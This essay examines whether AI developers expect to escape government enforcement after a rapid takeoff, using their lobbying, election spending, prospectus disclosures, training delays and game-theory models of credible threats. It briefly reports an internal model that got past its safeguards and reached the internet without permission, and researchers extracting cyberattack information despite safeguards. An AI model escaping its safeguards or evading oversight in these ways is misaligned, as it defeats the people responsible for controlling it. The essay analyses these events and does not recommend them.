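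We cannot tell from these interviews how many researchers hold the third belief. Concentration of power was one of the two concerns participants raised most often, but people can worry about it without expecting any company to overrule a government. Field and colleagues' summary of their results does not report how many participants expect that, and they describe the two earlier studies as mostly about bottlenecks and forecasts of ability. A survey could ask directly, for example, how likely it is that by 2035 an AI company could ignore an order from its own country's highest court.

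Some outside critics worry about something closer to government dependence on technology companies. In an opinion article in *The Indian Express*, Sharma and Monalisa argue that governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems that private companies build, but that technology companies are not replacing the state.

### Being the leader

The fourth belief cannot be accurate for everyone. If each of the five frontier companies puts its chance of gaining the one lasting lead at 50%, those chances add up to 250%. Only one company can win, so the true total cannot exceed 100%. At most two of the companies could be right, and then the other three would have no chance.

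The table shows how far off they would be on average. The last column assumes a 60% chance that no company ever gains a lasting lead. All figures are illustrative.

| Chance each company gives itself | Total for five companies | Average overestimate if one of them is sure to win | Average overestimate if there is a 40% chance that one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0 points | 12 points |
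| 30% | 150% | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50% | 250% | 30 points | 42 points |

A company might have good reasons for its confidence that outsiders cannot see, such as an unreleased model. This can explain why companies' estimates of their own chances sometimes add up to more than 100%, but not why they always would. A company with sound judgment would win about half of the races in which it gave itself a 50% chance, and five companies in the same races could not all do that. Some overconfidence is to be expected, because people who give a company a 5% chance of success are less likely to found or join it.

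Developers seldom publish numerical estimates of what they expect, but OpenAI's founders made a few estimates in their emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years but might not pass 50%. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that OpenAI should secure an overwhelming hardware advantage, and that with enough money it had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

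Musk was much more pessimistic about OpenAI. He told its leaders in January 2018 that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without dramatic action, and in December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at "0%. Not 1%". His forecasts assumed no great change in execution and resources, so OpenAI's later success does not prove him wrong. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise the money. Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. His belief that someone else would win led him to seek more money and a bigger project, and there is no sign in these emails that it made him more willing to wait.

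Overconfidence affects the fear of punishment less than the hope of winning. Suppose that each of the five companies gives itself a 50% chance of outgrowing the state, gives each rival 10%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the state keeps its power. Each company's q, the chance that the state loses its power to enforce the rules, is then 0.9. The companies can't all have a 50% chance of winning, but they can all be right about q, because the loss of enforcement would be the same event for all of them. They would be right if each company's true chance of winning were 18%. Showing them this arithmetic might lower their hopes of winning, but it would not make them more afraid of a fine.

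The result changes if a company's confidence in winning lowers the probability it gives to the state staying in control. A company that gave itself a 50% chance and each of its four rivals 2% would have a q of 0.58. A regulator would gain a lot by persuading that company that it was no likelier to win than its rivals, because all five would then have 2% and q would fall to 0.1.

Overconfidence can also make shortcuts more tempting. The earlier examples assumed that a shortcut adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of winning. If it instead raises that chance by a tenth of its current value, a company that puts its chance at 50% expects to gain five points, worth $50 billion in a race for $1 trillion. A company that puts its chance at 20% expects to gain only two points, worth $20 billion. With an expected forfeiture of $500 billion, the first company expects to profit from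 the breach if q is above 0.9, and the second if q is above 0.96.

### What the speakers stood to gain

Much of this evidence comes from people who were asking for money. Anthropic's claim about a lasting lead appeared in a pitch to investors, who will pay more for a company that competitors cannot catch. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that there was a very large appetite to invest. Brockman may well have believed the forecast, but it also supported his case for investment. Nolan (2026) noted in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that calling a model too powerful to release could benefit a company preparing to sell shares.

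Forecasts also help with hiring. In a February 2016 email, Musk urged his colleagues to recruit the best people in the world and to give the company "a high sense of urgency". He also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his figures for DeepMind may have been higher than he believed.

Critics distrust Amodei's warnings for similar reasons. Quartz said they came from "a podium built out of venture capital". They reminded a climate reporter at The New Republic of fossil-fuel companies, which backed efforts to play down global warming and later began to imitate the scientists' warnings. Amodei rejects the idea that the industry has a marketing problem and says he has a duty to be open about risks. His warnings can be sincere and still make his product look powerful, since only a very powerful technology could be so dangerous. They also have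 a downside for Anthropic, because they give governments a reason to regulate it.

A company has little to gain from saying it holds the third belief, that it will soon be too strong for the state to punish. An executive who told a government this would be inviting it to act immediately. Expressing the first two beliefs, in a fast takeoff and a lasting lead, attracts investors. Public statements therefore probably exaggerate how many people in the industry hold the first two beliefs and understate how many hold the third, so an executive's silence about the state is weak evidence that he expects to obey it.

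Statements that carry a risk for the speaker deserve more weight. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their main funder when they told Musk in an email that he might become a dictator. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. But the email also supported their side in a negotiation, and OpenAI published it years later while defending itself against Musk, after choosing which messages to release and what to redact.

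Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that neither was acting responsibly, according to Sharma and Monalisa. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and some researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his concern. By this account, a company that sees the danger may refuse to slow down because it expects a competitor to continue. This is good evidence that some staff take a fast takeoff seriously, but Coxon was warning about a disaster and does not seem to have expected his employer to end up ruling anyone.

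Even people who sincerely hold these beliefs may not act on them. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed him on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

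## What developers' conduct shows about their fear of regulation

Lobbyists, lawyers and postponed training runs cost money, so a developer's conduct may reveal expectations that its executives would not state publicly. A developer sure that it would outgrow the state's control would have little reason to spend money on the government's long-term goodwill. American AI companies spent record sums on politics in 2026, which suggests that they fear government action. They may fear only action in the near term, however, so the spending does not show that they expect Congress and the courts to constrain them much later.

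### Obstruction before takeoff and punishment after it

Before takeoff, a government can obstruct a developer by refusing a licence, halting a training run, restricting its chips or taking over the company. After takeoff, a government that still has the power can punish the developer for its earlier conduct. A developer confident of gaining a decisive advantage if nobody interferes need not fear that punishment, but it still has to worry about being obstructed first.

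Suppose that such a developer puts q at 1 for every sanction due after takeoff, and that winning is worth $1 trillion, as in the earlier examples. A law that delayed its training by six months while rivals abroad carried on would lower its chance of winning by ten points, a loss of $100 billion. Lobbying that cut the chance of such a law from 30% to 29% would therefore be worth $1 billion to it, even though fines due after takeoff would not influence it. The more the developer expects to win, and the more each month of delay would hurt its chances, the more it should be willing to pay for lobbying.

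Most political activity therefore looks the same whichever fear motivates it. The table lists what each kind of developer would find worth doing.

| Conduct | Developer that fears only obstruction | Developer that also fears punishment years later |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying against licences, pauses and chip limits | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Paying to elect friendly members of the next Congress | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
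| Seeking caps on damages or immunity from lawsuits | Worthwhile only if cases could end before takeoff | Worthwhile |
| Keeping records that would prove compliance in ten years | Pointless | Worthwhile |
| Accepting heavy damages in exchange for looser licensing | A bargain | A gamble |

### Lobbying

Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. In the third quarter Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports. Their nine-month totals were therefore $5.64 million and $3.75 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group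 Project On Government Oversight, connects the rise with bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of greater regulation.

Part of the rise in AI developers' lobbying spending comes from young companies catching up with older ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million a quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company with Anthropic's revenue would have reason to hire as many lobbyists as Microsoft even if it did not expect a takeoff.

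The sums are also very small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so its lobbying cost about 17 minutes of sales. Adding the $40 million that Anthropic gave to a political group, described below, brings the total to about $46 million. If this money lowered the chance of the state destroying a $1 trillion company by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction would be worth $1 billion to a developer with q at zero and $50 million to one with q at 0.95. The spending is therefore compatible with almost any value of q short of certainty.

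The issues the companies lobbied on are better evidence of their fear of regulation than the amounts they spent. In the third quarter, Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls on chips, child safety online, an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data centres bear their own electricity costs. All of these would affect the company within a few years. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and on safety oversight, which could also obstruct it soon.

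OpenAI also lobbied on copyright and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Copyright owners mostly sue over past copying, and an antitrust exemption protects against lawsuits and prosecutions that could come years after companies share information. This lobbying fits a company that expects courts to keep working. But even this is weak evidence of what OpenAI expects in the 2030s, because copyright cases are already before the courts and companies might need the exemption to begin coordinating on safety.

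Anthropic has sometimes lobbied in ways that antagonised government officials. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that it urged members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. White House staff were angry, and most other technology executives were then trying to win the administration's favour. A company that cared only about avoiding trouble with the federal government would have kept quiet.

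### Campaign money

The industry has spent far more on elections than on lobbying, and it has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to the main committee of Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

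Public First spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterm elections and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of them in safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Manhattan primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

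The main dispute between the networks is whether one federal system should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. An override would help a developer in a hurry, which would have to watch one legislature instead of fifty-one. It would also help an ordinary software company with customers in every state. Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, so its donors presumably think the Congress elected that year will still be worth influencing. Some may not expect a takeoff before then, and those who do could regard their donations as insurance.

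Brockman gave the money as a private individual. He backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to the New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which suggests that reputation mattered to him too. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes this change to public hostility towards AI.

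The crypto industry's main committee spent $166 million on the same elections, more than AI developers, who have much more money and arguably more to lose. This could mean AI developers fear Congress less than crypto companies do, or that they thought voters would punish any candidate they openly supported.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. About 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some are risks from AI itself, which Anthropic says could be "catastrophic or existential". Others come from government, including political backlash, disproportionate regulatory action and a repeat of the June 2026 export restrictions. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports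 that the filing also lists possible nationalization and the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which Anthropic says could harm its reputation however the courts decide it.

An export order or a nationalization would obstruct Anthropic most if it came while the company was still racing its competitors. A company convinced that it would become powerful would have as much reason to fear either one as any other company.

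Lists of this kind are a poor guide to what managers think is likely, because a company that leaves out a risk may face shareholder lawsuits if it happens, while adding another paragraph takes little effort. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. The care that went into the list is better evidence than any item on it, since it shows that Anthropic's lawyers expect courts to be able to punish a misleading prospectus. However, American law gives buyers at most three years to bring such a case, so this is evidence of what the lawyers expect only until about the end of 2029.

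Anthropic's prospectus also contains evidence in the other direction. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The company also tells investors that its models might improve so quickly that it would not have time to evaluate and safeguard them.

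Anthropic thus appears to hold the first of the four beliefs behind an expected decisive advantage, that progress may soon become very fast. It also seems to think that whoever falls behind will stay behind, at least commercially. Neither belief is about the power of the state, but together they show how much an early rule could harm the company, because a law that banned or delayed the use of AI to build AI would interfere with a central part of its plan.

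Anthropic's founders have also arranged to keep control. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues, and the founders decide together how to vote it. A separate trust elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can overrule it. The arrangement will eventually end, though he expects it to last well past the date by which Anthropic anticipates superhuman AI.

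Founders who thought their company was about to become enormously powerful would want a share that carries 50.1% of the votes. So would founders who merely disliked taking orders from fund managers, and several large technology companies have similar arrangements. The share is also worth something only while courts recognize it. If judges lost their authority over the company, control would pass to whoever could direct the AI systems, and the share might not help the founders much.

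Anthropic's creditors do not seem to expect the courts to lose their power over the company soon. Mowshowitz reports that its junior debt trades at a yield of around 8.5%. A lender who could earn 4% safely elsewhere, and who saw a 10% chance each year of losing everything because no court could make Anthropic pay, would want a yield of nearly 16%. A yield of 8.5% would compensate that lender for only about a 4% annual chance of total loss from all causes, including ordinary bankruptcy. The calculation has a large gap, because a company too powerful for the courts might still repay its debts, which would by then be trivial to it. The yield also reflects what lenders believe, and Anthropic's managers may be better informed or more excitable.

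### Asking for rules

Developers have also publicly asked for regulation, which seems hard to reconcile with a plan to escape it. Amodei's June essay called for mandatory tests and government power to block releases. In July more than 1,100 staff signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

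On 30 November both leading companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Amodei still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

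The power to block training matters most here. A company that expected to become more powerful than the state could accept a ban on public releases fairly easily, since it could keep its best model for itself and use it to build the next one. It could accept an inspector with authority over internal training only if it thought Congress would never grant that authority.

Congress may well not act in time. Amodei wrote in June that it can take several years to act, long enough for AI to become what he calls a country of geniuses. A developer that agreed with him could ask for strict laws, get credit for doing so and expect to have built that kind of AI before they passed. His June proposal also gave companies some protection by limiting the blocking power to four named risks and including safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those conditions are reasonable, but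 a company afraid of being singled out would also ask for them.

Most of the staff gain if their employers grow quickly, and slowing a competitor does little for an individual engineer, so sincere worry is the simplest explanation of their signatures. Signing alongside a thousand others is not much of a sacrifice, though, and the letter shows what employees wanted, which may differ from what their managers expect.

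### Would the rules help against rivals?

Critics argue that AI developers support regulation out of self-interest. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He later compared the proposed testing agency to the queue at a driving-licence office. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

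Whether a rule favors the company that supports it depends on which competitors the rule reaches. The mandatory tests Amodei supports would apply above a threshold of computing power, so they would fall mainly on a handful of companies that can all afford them. Small startups would be exempt, and they pose little threat to Anthropic anyway. The charge of self-interest fits export controls better. Amodei supports tighter limits on the chips that reach China, whose developers' open-weight models compete with Claude. He justifies the limits by the danger of authoritarian governments leading in AI, and both that concern and commercial interest may motivate him.

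The speed limit is harder to explain as a way to win. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each generation of models takes half as long as the one before, but that the first takes six months. A developer that starts three months ahead would be four generations ahead before the end of the first year. Now suppose that the law requires developers to wait 75 days after each generation before starting work on the next. Generations would then arrive at least 75 days apart, so a three-month lead could never amount to more than two generations. The company with the best chance of a decisive advantage would lose the most from this rule.

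A request for a speed limit is some evidence that Anthropic does not expect to win outright, or does not want to. But a company that feared a rival's victory would ask for the same thing. In November 2026, the leading companies were so close that none could be confident of winning, so a limit on whoever pulled ahead appealed to all of them. Human researchers and older models could also keep working during the wait, which would weaken the limit.

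The companies insist that any restraint apply to all developers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI wants shared standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Fear of losing a race would explain this, but so would a sincere wish to make the whole industry safer, since one company stopping would change little if the others carried on.

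### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily postponed its next training run. The run had been due to start in November and will now start in January, a delay of at least six weeks, which the company wants to use to make the model more secure and better aligned. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

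If the delay is real, it is the most expensive item on this list. Six weeks is about four times the gap between the three leading companies' flagship releases that month. If the delay lowered Anthropic's chance of winning a $1 trillion race by even one percentage point, the expected loss was $10 billion, over 200 times what it spent on lobbying and donations. The 14-day wait is a much smaller burden, since it would add only about ten weeks over five generations and exempts work on safety.

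Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the sceptical account. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days earlier. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it as a risk that might reduce revenue. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or can check the new one, and the products due that quarter appeared on time. The shares rose about 7% the morning after the news, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

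Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can therefore believe the company's account of its own restraint mainly because of an ordinary penalty that applies after the fact.

The delay also had a commercial purpose that did not depend on publicity. The developer used part of it to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the model. A developer that wanted a lasting lead would want this protection at least as much as one worried about terrorists.

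Amodei writes openly that a good reputation helps Anthropic recruit. He says that thousands of candidates have joined, many because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, rivals then copy the practice, which he calls a race to the top. This makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic adopts such practices for its reputation or out of concern, because in his theory reputation is a means of acting on that concern. His account implies that Anthropic expects to need human recruits for some years, since a company about to replace its researchers with AI would need them less.

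Other choices lost the company money or favour with no obvious return. Amodei says Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It also lost federal business by refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Neither decision fits a company that aims only to reach takeoff first or only to placate the government.

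### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman, who signed it, write that they want many companies to succeed and do not want a race with a single winner.

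Diario TI notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role. It relies on an agreement among companies, and OpenAI has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. A developer afraid of obstruction would prefer such an agreement to an agency with the power to stop it. But it would be unfair to conclude much from one short essay. Business Standard reports that in 2023 Altman and other OpenAI leaders proposed international oversight, with independent inspections and possible limits on dangerous systems.

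OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. When it paused, it already had reason to fear a government reaction, and the Federal Trade Commission later sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information about safety incidents. A company might pause work after such an incident because it fears its model, its regulator or its own staff, and outsiders could not tell which from the pause alone.

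### Liability and the change since 2024

The best test of whether a developer fears later punishment is which kind of rule it prefers. In the 2024 debate over California's bill, Anthropic preferred liability for actual catastrophes to enforcement before any harm. A developer certain of escaping the courts would make the same choice, because it would never expect to be held liable. There is also an innocent explanation. Amodei says that rules written too early may waste effort, and that under a rigid list of requirements, 95% of a company's compliance work could go to things that turn out to matter very little.

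By November 2026 the position had changed. Quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they obey a new AI law. He also says that liability alone cannot ensure safety and that states should be free to go beyond a federal law. A developer that feared only obstruction would accept liability but resist new rules and state laws, while one that feared only lawsuits would ask for immunity in return for accepting the new rules, as companies in other industries often do.

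Amodei's position fits neither, which makes sincere concern more plausible in his case than in most. But a company that expected no such law to pass could take the same position. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability but doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have any real force. He notes that evaluators already inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence outright. The bill is a harsher test of how much obstruction the companies would accept, and Amodei's essay stops well short of supporting such a ban.

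## Can a state credibly signal that it will keep its authority?

Developers spend money to influence what governments may do in the next few years, but little of that spending shows whether they expect to face a court in the 2030s. A government could try to persuade them now that they will still be answerable to courts then. Announcing that the law will always apply to AI companies would achieve little, because a government about to lose its power would announce the same thing.

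### What makes a threat believable

A signal is credible if a state unable or unwilling to keep its authority would lose too much by sending it, or could not send it at all. The idea owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in the 1950s how the United States could convincingly threaten nuclear war on behalf of an ally when the war would also destroy the United States. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) explains his answer, which was that a state can make a threat believable by making it impossible, or extremely damaging, to back down. Schelling wanted "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" when the time came to carry the threat out. The EU's AI Act falls well short of that, since the Commission may fine a developer but doesn't have to.

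*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something now, such as moving troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

Suppose a determined government would pay up to $50 billion to keep AI developers obedient, and a half-hearted one up to $5 billion. Both would spend $2 billion on a new enforcement agency, so a developer couldn't tell from that spending which kind of government it faced. Spending $10 billion would show that the government was determined, because a half-hearted one wouldn't spend that much.

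*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs are paid now, but the state can recover them by carrying out its threat. For example, a government would incur a reducible cost if it hired 500 extra prosecutors and could cover their salaries only from the fines they won. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more persuasive than a free one even when they were low, while the other kinds of cost did so only when they were high. If this result carries over to companies, hiring the prosecutors might persuade AI developers, but a small grant to a testing agency would not.

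Reiter doubts that states tie their hands at all. He argues that even during the Cold War, governments kept their commitments flexible because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. A government that relies on an AI company has a similar reason to avoid a law that would force it to shut the company down after a serious breach. It would probably prefer a law that let officials choose a smaller penalty, and the company would know that they might.

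### Will, present reach and reach after takeoff

A developer that disregards the law may be doubting any of three things about the state.

| What the developer doubts | What it believes | What could change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The state's present will | Officials would not dare to act against a company they need | An act that costs the government something |
| The state's present reach | An order would fail even if officials gave it | An order that works |
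| The state's reach after takeoff | An order that works today would fail against a much stronger company | A change in what the state will be able to do by then |

A costly signal can reveal how much a leader cares about a dispute, because he knows this and his opponent does not. But no government knows whether it could control an AI company after a takeoff, so it cannot reveal this through a signal, however costly. Developers may be better informed than officials, because they see their unreleased models first. Tying its hands would not help the government either. Even a president who would lose the next election if he let a company off could not punish one that his police could no longer reach.

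Spending can help if it also makes the state stronger. Quek cites research by Branislav Slantchev showing that mobilising troops both costs money and raises the chance of victory. Similarly, a government that bought its own computers and hired its own AI researchers would give developers reason to lower q, the probability that enforcement is lost, even if they ignored its motives.

The state can also partly make up for a high q by showing that it is willing to act, because the expected sanction depends on both. If a developer's q is 0.9 and it sees a 5% chance that a government still in power would bring and win a case for the forfeiture of a $1 trillion company, its expected loss is $5 billion. That is less than the $10 billion that one extra percentage point in the chance of winning the race was worth in the earlier examples. If a show of determination raised the 5% to 20%, the expected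 loss would be $20 billion, and a shortcut that added one point would no longer be worth taking. A shortcut that added ten points would still be worth taking, and no show of determination would affect a developer whose q is 1.

### Why a developer cannot bind its future self

If a state and a developer both expect a takeoff, the state might offer to leave the developer alone now in exchange for a promise to obey the law afterwards. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which builds on earlier work by Fearon, explains why bargains like this can fail. The side that is gaining power cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it is strong enough to break it. Knowing this, the other side may prefer to fight while it still has the upper hand, although both would be better off if the promise could be trusted.

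In Powell's model, two states share a stream of benefits, and either can fight to take all of it. Suppose instead that a state and an AI developer share the benefits of the AI industry, and that fighting means the state tries to seize the company. The developer has a 5% chance of prevailing today and a 40% chance after takeoff, and the fight would permanently destroy a fifth of the industry's value. If the state fights now, it can expect 95% × 80%, or 76%, of the original benefits. If it waits, the developer can later demand as much as it could expect from a fight, 40% × 80%, or 32%. That leaves the state with 68%, so it does better by fighting now. If takeoff raised the developer's chance only to 15%, the state would keep 88% by waiting and would have no reason to fight.

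When both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, the general condition for fighting now is

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the stronger-growing side's chance of prevailing and d is the share of the benefits that a fight destroys. With d at 0.2, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points.

A company and its own government can usually make binding agreements, because a court can enforce them against both. Powell notes that commitment problems also arise within countries that lack the rule of law. A developer with a decisive advantage would create the same problem even in a country with excellent courts, because those courts could no longer enforce a contract against it. Its managers might sign sincerely, but they or their successors could later break the agreement. The state cannot bind itself either, since one Congress cannot commit the next to spare a company that held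 back.

Under the model, a developer has a reason to become indispensable. If closing the company would also cripple hospitals, banks and the army, d might be 0.4, and the developer's chance of prevailing would have to rise by 67 percentage points before the state preferred to act. A state that intends to act would therefore do better to act before its agencies depend on the company.

A developer that expects the state to act first has a reason to hide its progress. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that if states can see one another's military investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid build-ups, and peace prevails. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rivals with a finished weapon, and rivals who foresee this may attack without conclusive evidence. Officials can see an AI developer's data centres more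 easily than its research methods. A company that had just automated its research might therefore keep quiet about it, and officials might mistakenly raid a company that had not.

Developers have less incentive to hide their progress while they need investors and recruits, because they attract both by advertising rapid progress. They also sell their models, which lets officials test them. The incentive to hide is strongest for a developer that no longer needs outside money, and by then officials may have little time to discover what it has hidden.

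*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models the same shifting power but lets the two sides bargain over the sources of that power, such as weapons and troop positions, as well as over territory. War then never happens in the model, however large or rapid the shift, because the rising side can give up enough of its future strength to make its promise believable. The Soviet Union did something like this in 1962, when it took its missiles out of Cuba before they could change the balance of power.

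An AI developer could give up computing power or accept a limit on the speed of its research. But Chadefaux also shows how such negotiations can fail, and each of his obstacles applies to AI. Third parties are one obstacle, since a developer that holds back may lose to a foreign rival. Domestic politics can also block a deal. Finally, the sources of power may be valuable for other reasons, which is true of data centres but not of cannons. A developer that handed over half its chips to reassure the government would also lose much of its revenue.

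A state that can't tell whether a developer's cooperation is sincere could still impose mild limits on the developer. *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that when a declining state practises limited containment short of war, a rising state has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so its friendly acts are better evidence of its intentions. The same might be true of a company, because if good behaviour earned complete freedom, an ambitious developer would behave well until it was strong enough to stop.

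### A sanction has to depend on conduct

Preventive action responds to a company's growing power, whether or not the company has broken any rule, so it doesn't necessarily encourage obedience. A sanction encourages obedience only if breaking the rules makes it more likely. For a developer deciding whether to comply, the relevant figure is

(chance of the sanction after a breach − chance of the sanction after complying) × (1 − q) × S

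Suppose the government might impose a loss of $100 billion on a developer with q at zero. If the chance of that loss is 40% after a breach and zero otherwise, the developer's expected gain from complying is $40 billion. If the chance is 40% after a breach and 30% even for a company that obeys every rule, the expected gain is only $10 billion. A government of the second kind is more frightening but has much less influence over the developer's conduct.

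If companies that refuse dangerous requests from officials are more likely to be punished than companies that agree to them, the threat of punishment encourages dangerous behavior. Some recent government action against AI companies raises this problem.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got the model to give information on how to carry out a cyberattack, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day.

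The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. On 30 June they lifted the order, which had lasted 18 days, after Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity queries and send them to a weaker model.

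This shows that the state is currently willing to use its authority. The administration interrupted the business of one of the country's most valuable companies, and of customers throughout the economy, over a fault that Anthropic described as narrow. The order also worked within hours, whereas a fine under the EU's AI Act could take years. Losing eighteen days is serious in a race this close.

The order is weaker evidence of the state's present reach than it seems, because Anthropic obeyed and nobody learned what would have happened if it had refused. Its obedience was unsurprising, since wilful violations of American export controls can carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The order also mainly restricted who could use the models. Anthropic's American researchers could have kept using them to build the next generation, though losing the help of every foreign colleague would have slowed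 them down. A developer that cared only about winning a race might respond by keeping its best model in-house, where fewer outsiders could find a fault that alarmed the government.

Government organisations were the first customers to regain access. That exception was sensible, since a model that finds security flaws helps the people who defend official networks. It also shows an early dependence that could make a government reluctant to use such an order again.

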